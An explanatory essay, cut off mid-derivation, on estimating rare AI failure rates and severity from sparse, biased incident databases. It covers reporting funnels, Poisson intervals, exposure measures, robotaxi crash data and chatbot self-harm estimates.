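# Estimating rare AI failure rates from sparse and biased incident records

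## What do AI incident records contain, and what is a failure rate?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager, and a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a language model invented. Since 2018, several groups have collected such events in public databases so that engineers and regulators can learn from them. These databases are hard to use for estimating how often AI systems fail seriously and how bad the failures get, because serious failures are rare, few people have a duty to report them, and most of those on record are there because a journalist wrote a story and a volunteer or a program found it. Insurers, epidemiologists and ecologists have long estimated rates from records with the same problems. Their methods can be applied to AI if the analyst knows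 what a single entry represents.

### The main records

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The system has a causal role if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The database normally excludes benchmark failures, ordinary service outages and laboratory demonstrations of an attack. A robot's dangerous movement counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually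 not if the robot's own safeguard shuts it down. A rate computed from AIID therefore usually leaves out malfunctions that the system's own safeguards caught.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had come across an article and passed it on. The group of contributors was even narrower two years earlier. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traced about half of the incidents at that time to four named people. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

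The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) compiles its records from news articles without volunteers. The news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. The pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the average daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and by December 5 OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. Many of the hazards are warnings, such as Bill Gates telling the US Congress to expect large cyberattacks,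 so anyone counting failures has to exclude them first.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider. For example, one entry concerns Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, which other databases might not count as an incident. Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, when AIID had 657. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure that nobody hears about.

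In the United States, crash reports for automated vehicles come from companies and don't depend on press coverage. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or supervised driver assistance. Mengesha and colleagues place such filings in their top tier of evidence, direct measurement. Road vehicles also have the advantage that their miles are counted. Waymo, a robotaxi operator, announced in February 2026 that its vehicles had passed 200 million fully autonomous miles. No comparable public figure exists for most other uses of AI.

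### One entry, one victim or thousands

In these databases, it is easy to confuse reports, which are documents, with events and harmed people. The title of McGregor's (2026) talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives AIID's total that May, a little over four reports for each incident. Under their rules, editors add a second article about the same crash, or a lawsuit two years later, to the existing entry. The rules also let them keep one entry for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single episode within it, so the same harm can appear in the database twice.

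The number of people an entry covers varies far more. AIID's Incident 1566 covers one resident of Indore, India, who reportedly lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam, while Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned wrongly. In AIM, one entry from December 2026 describes an 81-year-old man in Taiwan who lost nothing because bank staff spotted the scam. Another covers a year of AI-assisted fraud in Brazil, with losses of up to 57.8 billion reais.

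Some ambiguity in counting incidents is unavoidable. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start or end date, and editors can treat it as one incident or as one per family. Both counts are defensible, but they differ by orders of magnitude.

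The number of entries in an incident database can greatly understate or overstate the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID and AIM for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among US users. AIID had two matching entries for 2024, each recording a single suicide. Its twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. AIM's entry count was instead too high. Its 77 matches for 2025 fell to three individual cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories.

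Incidents can also enter AIID years after they happen. Incident 1476, one of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, concerns an arrest in June 2021. If an analyst divides the number of entries added in 2026 by the amount of AI use in 2026, the resulting rate will include failures from earlier years.

### The three factors behind a count

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a defined kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which such a failure could occur, for instance miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues propose defining both the failure and the exposure with a single question: "among these subjects in this situation, how many of these events per period?" In their self-harm case, the exposure is the set of conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These are a tiny fraction of all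 chatbot use, so dividing by all conversations would give a much smaller rate. With deliberate misuse, the exposure is often hard to determine, since nobody logs scammers' attempts. This is a large gap because MIT's charts of AIID, which rely on a language model's classifications, attribute about half of the incidents to intentional causes.

Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, in money, injuries or a graded scale.

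The reporting probability is the chance that a failure that occurred appears in a given record. Mengesha and colleagues describe reporting as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record of it and get that record to a person who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so moderate losses at each stage produce a severe loss overall. If half the cases pass each filter, 1.6% reach the database, and if 80% pass each filter, 26% do.

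These quantities fit together in one identity:

expected recorded count = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, two in every million go seriously wrong, and one in four of those failures is recorded in the database. Then 20 failures happen, and the database should contain about five of them. If ten are recorded the next year, at least three explanations are possible.

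| | Conversations | Failures per million | Reporting probability | Actual failures | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 2 | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rate doubles | 10 million | 4 | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |

A 26% rise in all three factors would also produce ten entries. The chatbot has become more dangerous to use in only one row of the table, and in the last row the only change is that people are paying more attention. The analyst estimates the failure rate by dividing the count by both the exposure and the reporting probability, so if either is wrong by some factor, the estimated rate is wrong by the same factor. If the true reporting probability is 0.05 and the analyst assumes 0.25, the estimated rate is five times too low.

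For the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage figures and OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the number of failures grew by two-thirds even though the failure rate fell from 0.6 per relevant conversation to 0.33. Matching AIID entries rose from two to twelve over the same period. The estimates rely on the big assumption that other companies' chatbots behave much like ChatGPT. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, use grew and the failure rate fell in only 59% of the draws.

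The reporting probability is rarely the same for every failure. Dramatic harms to articulate people in English-speaking countries are much more likely to be recorded than slow or diffuse ones. Suppose there are 100 minor failures, each with a 1% chance of being recorded, and two fatal ones, each with a 50% chance. On average, the record will contain one minor failure and one fatal one. Fatal failures then make up half the entries but only about 2% of all failures, so the bias distorts the apparent severity of failures as well as their number.

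### Chance, prior belief and heavy tails

The identity gives an expected count, and real counts scatter around it. If failures happen independently of one another and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. It has one parameter, the mean μ, and the probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

If each failure also has the same independent chance of entering the record, the recorded count is Poisson too, and its mean is the product of the three factors. For the chatbot with five expected entries, the count falls between three and seven in about three years out of four. Even if use, safety and reporting don't change, it reaches ten or more in about 3% of years, so luck is a fourth, though unlikely, explanation for the doubled count.

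In a Poisson distribution the variance, the usual measure of spread, equals the mean. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed, as AIID's new entries are. Atherton's roundups list 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January, 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. The mean is 116.5 and the variance is about 454, nearly four times as large. A Poisson process with a constant rate would produce a spread that wide less than one time in a hundred. Atherton attributes a cluster of entries, which accounts for a good part of the excess, to a deliberate search back through local coverage in Kosovo after reports of manipulated media around its election. Events that arrive in bunches are not independent, and a margin of error that ignores the bunching will be too narrow.

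When there are only a few events, the analyst's prior beliefs matter a good deal. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the analyst sees the record, and the posterior is that distribution updated using the record. Suppose a system's failure rate is either 1 or 4 per million conversations, with even odds, and every failure gets reported. One million conversations produce three failures. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of that result is 6.1% at the lower rate and 19.5% at the higher one. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results to add up to one gives a 76% chance that the higher rate is the true one. If the analyst had started out 90% sure of the lower rate, the same three failures would have raised the probability of the higher rate from 10% to only 26%. A hundred million conversations would be enough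 to identify the true rate under either prior, but analysts studying rare failures seldom have that much evidence.

Severity needs its own distribution, and for many kinds of loss that distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, two kinds of loss might each have a 1% chance of exceeding $1 million. If the first has an exponential tail, its chance of exceeding $2 million is 1 in 10,000, and its chance of exceeding $10 million is 1 in 10^20. If the second has a power-law tail in which doubling the loss halves the chance, those chances are 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Records that stop at $1 million could look similar in both cases.

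In practice, when losses are heavy-tailed, their average can depend on the single largest case. Five AIID entries from the May to July 2026 batch give losses in their titles of roughly $2,000, $13,000, $14,000, $200,000 and $1 million (some of these may be Canadian dollars). The average is about $246,000, but without the largest it would be $57,000. A sixth entry, about a platform that scam networks reportedly used, lists their proceeds as $75 million, and including it raises the average to $12.7 million. Part of that increase comes from comparing a network with single victims, since an entry's severity depends on how much the editors include in it. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, such jumps continue however carefully the editors work. In the most extreme of these distributions, including the power law above, the mean is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never converges.

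## How closely do recorded incidents follow actual failures?

The reporting probability is the hardest to measure of the three factors behind a recorded count, because the record doesn't show how many failures went unreported. Analysts can reason through the steps by which a harm becomes a database entry. For self-driving cars, they can also compare the entries with crash reports that companies must file by law.

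### What each filter removes

The six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe remove different harms. Detection removes harms that nobody notices. If a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes, for example, the rejected applicants see only a rejection. Attribution removes harms that people notice but blame on something else. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that employers don't have to disclose when they use AI to help screen candidates. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore never think of the software. Recording removes harms that leave no lasting trace, such as a phone call from a cloned voice that nobody taped.

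Incident records miss harms that companies and agencies don't disclose. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid documenting AI harms because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in court. Many collect complaints and bug reports instead, without calling them incidents. Companies also rarely comment on incidents that are already public. AIID's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no duty to publish the reports, which limits the law's usefulness to outside analysts.

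Incident databases miss public events that no volunteer or program picked up, such as one reported only in a local newspaper whose language no contributor reads. They also exclude events that don't fit their definition of an incident, and definitions vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm, while AIAAIC leaves out anything that never became public.

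The pass rates below are invented, but they follow Mengesha and colleagues' account of which harms are likely to be included.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Credit refusal caused by a postcode penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recording | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
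| Capture | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All six | 0.81 | 0.066 | 0.0012 |

At these rates, one entry stands for 1.2 crashes, 15 arrests or about 830 credit refusals.

Each pass rate has to be a share of the cases that passed the earlier filters. People with a good lawyer, for instance, are more likely both to learn that an algorithm was involved and to make the case public, so an analyst who estimates the two rates separately across all victims and multiplies them will get a reporting probability that is too low. Multiplying also compounds errors. If each of the six rates is off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 11. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying guesses can therefore show that a record is badly incomplete, but it isn't accurate enough to correct for the missing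 cases. Better estimates need outside evidence, such as the overlap between databases or statistical bounds.

### AIID against California's collision reports

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to check how well AIID tracks self-driving failures. AIID held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the DMV's file held 793 collisions. Even if every AIID incident had been a separate California collision, AIID would have covered less than a tenth of the collisions in the DMV's file.

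A small sample can still show when failures rise and fall, so Abraham and colleagues compared the two series month by month. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.123. A straight-line relationship with one series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Shifting AIID's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

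Counts this small would correlate weakly with actual collisions even without any bias. Suppose collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and a database has the same 1-in-15 chance of recording each one. Its monthly counts would be unbiased, but their expected correlation with the collisions would be only about 0.4. AIID's correlation was lower, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.33 based on 85 months of data, assuming the months are independent.

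Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month in each series into one of six phases, such as "no evidenced occurrence" and "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches happen by luck, and from how often each phase occurred in each series, the expected share of lucky matches was 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could:

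κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The preprint says the comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but gives its length as 85 months. The percentages fit 85 months, because 15.3% is 13 out of 85 and no whole number of months out of 74 produces it. The mistake is therefore probably in the dates, not the calculation. The abstract that Abraham and colleagues published for ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the kappa but doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it gives neither dates nor a number of months.

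Kappa is also a harsh measure here because 46 of the 85 months could never match. AIID had no incidents in those months, while the DMV series had no months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. That is a little better than the kappa suggests, but it could easily be luck. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in scope rather than missing reports. AIID includes incidents from several jurisdictions, incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, and one in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires.

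The clearest evidence that AIID's counts don't closely follow actual failures comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company that then competed with Waymo. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company suspended its operations. The DMV's file had been recording six to eight Cruise collisions a month, and after the suspension it recorded almost none. But AIID's self-driving count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst with only AIID's counts would not have known that most of a large fleet's collisions had stopped.

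Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from these records by reading them. To demonstrate this, they excluded the Teslas, concentrated on California and looked for when fleets arrived and left. They picked out Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked a wider rollout, and the October 2023 accident. They think the last two correspond to important breaks in the collision series.

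The fit is loose, since the nearest breaks their algorithm found in the DMV data are December 2021 and August 2023. The people doing the reading also already knew the industry's history, so a fair test would need a panel that didn't. A bigger limitation is that the researchers assumed companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. On that assumption, the reports can reveal changes in exposure, as the researchers acknowledge, but not in the failure rate.

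### Reporting delay and media attention

Recent months look safer than they were because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay distribution with a median of about 17 days, but the average delay was 170 days because a few reports came out very late. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay has been one day, and 97.7% have been reported within four months. Totals for earlier years also keep changing, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

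The standard correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of incidents expected to have appeared by now. If a fifth of last month's incidents have appeared so far, four entries give an estimate of 20. Dividing also magnifies chance variation, so two more or two fewer entries would change the estimate by ten. The method also fails if delays change, for instance because editors clear a backlog or a new law sets a deadline. McGregor told a workshop in May 2026 that nowcasting AI incidents is possible but "super hard".

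Media attention is more difficult to correct for. Abraham and colleagues measured it by Google searches for "deepfake". In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded deepfake incidents, after adjusting for time and the availability of deepfake software. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the estimate is very imprecise. Incidents also increase searches, since people look up deepfakes after a bad one makes the news. An analyst who removes all the variation associated with attention may therefore remove part of a real increase in harm.

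The databases can draw attention to the kinds of incidents they record. Early in 2026, a post on AIID's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and four days later the Guardian ran a headline about a study that had found such fraud on an "industrial scale". Such stories can prompt more people to recognise and submit cases.

### When a trend survives a constant bias

If the reporting probability stays the same, the record can still show the right trend. Between two periods,

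growth in recorded count = growth in exposure × growth in failure rate × growth in reporting probability

where each growth figure is the later value divided by the earlier one. A constant reporting probability contributes a factor of 1, whether it is 50% or 0.1%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time are more robust than estimates of absolute harm. The formula also shows how much constancy the analyst needs. If the recorded count grows sixfold while exposure triples, the failure rate has risen only if the reporting probability has less than doubled.

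The probability that a failure is reported often changes for reasons unrelated to safety. The OECD has used its current procedure for identifying incidents only since November 2024, so a comparison across that date mixes two methods. According to McGregor, AIID is still refining its criteria for accepting incidents.

A change in the mix of failures can make recorded incidents rise while actual failures fall, or the reverse, even when each kind of failure keeps the same chance of being recorded. Suppose again that minor failures have a 1% chance of being recorded and severe ones a 50% chance.

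| | Minor failures | Severe failures | All failures | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 15 |
| Second year | 600 | 30 | 630 | 21 |

In this example, failures fall by 38% while entries rise by 40%. Counting minor and severe failures separately solves the problem, but only because there are just two kinds of failure and their reporting probabilities are known.

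Newspapers are more likely to cover a new kind of harm, so the probability that any one incident is reported tends to drop as that harm becomes common. If newspapers run about ten stories a month on voice-cloning scams regardless of how many occur, the record will stay flat even when the scams increase.

False entries don't cancel out either, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. If a database gains 10 duplicates each year and its genuine entries double from 10 to 20, the total rises by only 50%, from 20 to 30.

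### Choosing an exposure measure

Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, even when every failure is recorded, and analysts often have several to choose from. Santoro suggests three for healthcare: every model output, every clinical decision that AI informs, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital links ten injuries to AI in a year that includes 200,000 model outputs, 5,000 AI-informed decisions and 1,000 such encounters. The failure rate is then 1 in 20,000 outputs, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 100 encounters. If new software doubles the number of outputs by adding background alerts, and injuries stay the same, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

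When analysts can't count exposure, they use a proxy that they expect to rise and fall with it. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues added up the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. A proxy has to grow at the same pace as exposure, but it doesn't have to match it in size. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in any period the study covered, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the stars had multiplied too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous per use or the proxy had outgrown actual use. Stars measure interest among programmers, and many scammers may use commercial services that have no stars.

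### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues carefully used proxies to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users. They scaled ChatGPT's weekly users up to all chatbots using web-traffic shares and took 18% of the total as American, which gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied an OpenAI figure from October 2025, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

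Summing these inputs over each year gives the totals reported earlier. Harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to 56% of its 2024 level.

Annual totals hide most of what happened during the year. The rough monthly estimates below use the same inputs, with the July user number interpolated.

| | Weekly US users | Relevant conversations in the month | Bad responses | Harmful conversations in the month |
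|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 1.0 million | 60% | 620,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

According to these figures, harm rose almost fivefold and then fell back to its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a single period.

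The 0.15% in the table appears in both harm and exposure, so it cancels when harm is divided by exposure, and errors in it don't affect the result. OpenAI calls such figures rough estimates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Errors in the number of users mostly cancel too. The fall in harm per exposure comes almost entirely from the drop in bad responses from 60% to 8%, and those shares come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

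OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's standards. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. A constant overstatement would affect the 4 million figure but not the trend. The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. Clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. If the drop from August onwards were 52%, harm per exposure for 2025 would be about 71% of its 2024 level instead of 56%.

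The boldest assumption is that other companies' chatbots matched ChatGPT, both in how often users raised self-harm and in how well the models responded. This assumption mattered more over time because ChatGPT's share of use fell to about 60% by the end of 2025. If the other chatbots had 40% of use from August and kept responding badly 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.4 million harmful conversations in 2025, and harm per exposure would be 73% of its 2024 level. If OpenAI's improvement was also only 52%, the figure would be 83%. Harm per exposure still falls in both cases, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. There would be no fall if the true share of bad responses in 2024 was about a third, and OpenAI published no results for the models older than GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had in early 2024.

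There is little evidence from other companies. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude using accounts that posed as teenagers' and found that it offered crisis resources and didn't give in when testers pushed back. This suggests that at least one competitor performed well in 2026, but a single test can't show a trend. Anthropic publishes results from its own suicide and self-harm evaluations, but they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's percentages. The largest gap in the evidence is on companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, so an average based mostly on ChatGPT may miss the group at greatest risk.

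In Mengesha and colleagues' simulation, 59% of draws showed growing use and a falling failure rate, 10% showed a rising failure rate, and 32% could not be classified. The simulation drew errors in harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. Errors shared by the two would cancel, so this choice probably overstates the uncertainty about the direction of the trend. The simulation also doesn't test whether OpenAI's numbers apply to everyone else.

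AIID alone would have given the opposite answer, because its matching entries rose sixfold while exposure tripled, suggesting that the failure rate had doubled. If the estimate above is right, the number of entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6-fold. Half of the twelve entries for 2025 were safety tests or composite stories, but even counting only the six individual cases, entries grew faster than the estimated harm.

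### Forecasts of recorded incidents

One forecast, which began as a hackathon project, puts the annual number of AIID incidents in 2030 at six to eleven times its recent level, which implies growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. Its developers fitted a Poisson regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, but allowed the growth rate to change around 2021, when the number of incidents began to climb. They also gave recent years more weight and scaled up the incomplete count for 2025.

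The developers tested the model by training it on earlier years, predicting 2022 to 2024, and comparing the results with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model didn't beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is weak evidence, because almost any model with built-in growth will beat a flat average in a year of rapid growth. The developers also used the errors from these three years to set the width of their forecast ranges, so they had no unused years left to check those ranges against. AIID's count rose from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025, a figure Globaia attributes to Stanford's AI Index. That 55% increase fits the forecast, but the model's data already included part of 2025.

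The developers say they are forecasting recorded incidents, not harm. A sixfold rise could mean that use triples and the reporting probability doubles while the failure rate per use stays the same. Their model also has no upper limit, although AI adoption can't grow forever and editors can only read so much. Eleven times the 2025 count would be about 4,000 incidents a year, or 11 a day. People curate the database by hand, on a budget that McGregor (2026) calls tight in *Funding the AIID*. If the editors can't keep up, the count will level off even if failures continue to rise.

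## What can be concluded from a few failures, or none?

Suppose for now that every failure is reported and the exposure is known. The failure rate is still uncertain because luck has a large effect on small counts. A chatbot that fails seriously once in a billion conversations will probably have no serious failures in 100 million of them, and neither will one that fails five times as often.

### No failures

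If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n units of exposure is exp(−λn), which is the Poisson formula with k = 0. To find an upper bound on the rate, the analyst asks how high it could be before a clean record had only a 5% chance:

exp(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/n

After n units without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

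Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives lethal advice less than once per billion conversations. To support the claim with a clean record, it needs 3 billion conversations. Ten million would give an upper bound of 300 per billion.

A chatbot can be safer than the company claims and still fail a test that requires 3 billion conversations without a failure. If the true rate is one failure per 2 billion conversations, the chance of passing is only 22%. At one per 10 billion, it is 74%. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 billion conversations in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

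The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible high rates were to begin with. The difference matters when someone picks a system because its record is clean. If 20 chatbots all fail at a rate of 3/n, on average one of them will have no failures.

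### A handful of failures

With one or more failures, the analyst can calculate an exact Poisson interval. Its lower end is the expected count at which seeing k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the expected count at which seeing k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Tables of the chi-squared distribution give both:

lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

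The first number in each bracket is the quantile and the second is the degrees of freedom. Dividing both ends by the exposure turns them into rates.

| Failures seen | Lower end | Upper end | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.80 | 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 | 121.6 | 1.5 |

The upper end for zero failures is 3.69 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above it.

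*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that a 2024 study of Waymo's insurance claims by Di Lillo and colleagues found two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. That is 0.079 claims per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.0096 (0.242 ÷ 25.3) to 0.286 (7.22 ÷ 25.3), so the upper limit is about thirty times the lower. The nine property-damage claims over the same distance give an interval from 0.16 to 0.68, where the upper limit is about four times the lower.

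Two claims can be enough for a comparison. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 25 claims over the same distance. If that benchmark is right, even the upper end of Waymo's interval is about 71% below the human rate. The data therefore support "much better than human drivers" quite well, but an insurer setting a price would still be unsure of Waymo's rate by a factor of 30.

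### What more miles have narrowed

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. It doesn't give the number of these crashes on its summary page, but the percentages imply that there were three. Its earlier figures, for 220.6 million miles to March, also imply three.

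| Outcome | Miles | Count | 95% interval per million miles | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily-injury claims, 2024 study | 25.3 million | 2 | 0.0096–0.286 | 30 |
| Serious-injury crashes to March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3 | 0.0028–0.040 | 14 |
| Serious-injury crashes to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 | 0.0023–0.032 | 14 |
| Any-injury crashes to June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 183 | 0.58–0.78 | 1.3 |

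The 51 million miles driven between March and June lowered both ends of the serious-injury interval by about a fifth. The ratio between the ends stayed the same because it depends only on the number of crashes. The interval for any-injury crashes is far narrower in relative terms because there were about 60 times as many of them. These rates can't be compared directly with those in the claims study, since Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reports an injury, whoever was at fault.

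An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion for less serious crashes. It counted 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, according to Claims Journal (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates over roughly 50 million miles of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Poisson interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

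Driving more miles doesn't reduce errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human any-injury rate because, by one federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place and its effect on the margin of error is hard to calculate. With 183 crashes, this uncertainty may matter as much as chance.

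### Starting from a prior

An analyst can use a prior to add relevant knowledge from before the record began. For a Poisson count, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. The update takes three steps.

1. The prior density at failure rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b.
2. The probability of seeing k failures in n units of exposure is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ).
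3. Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate b + n.

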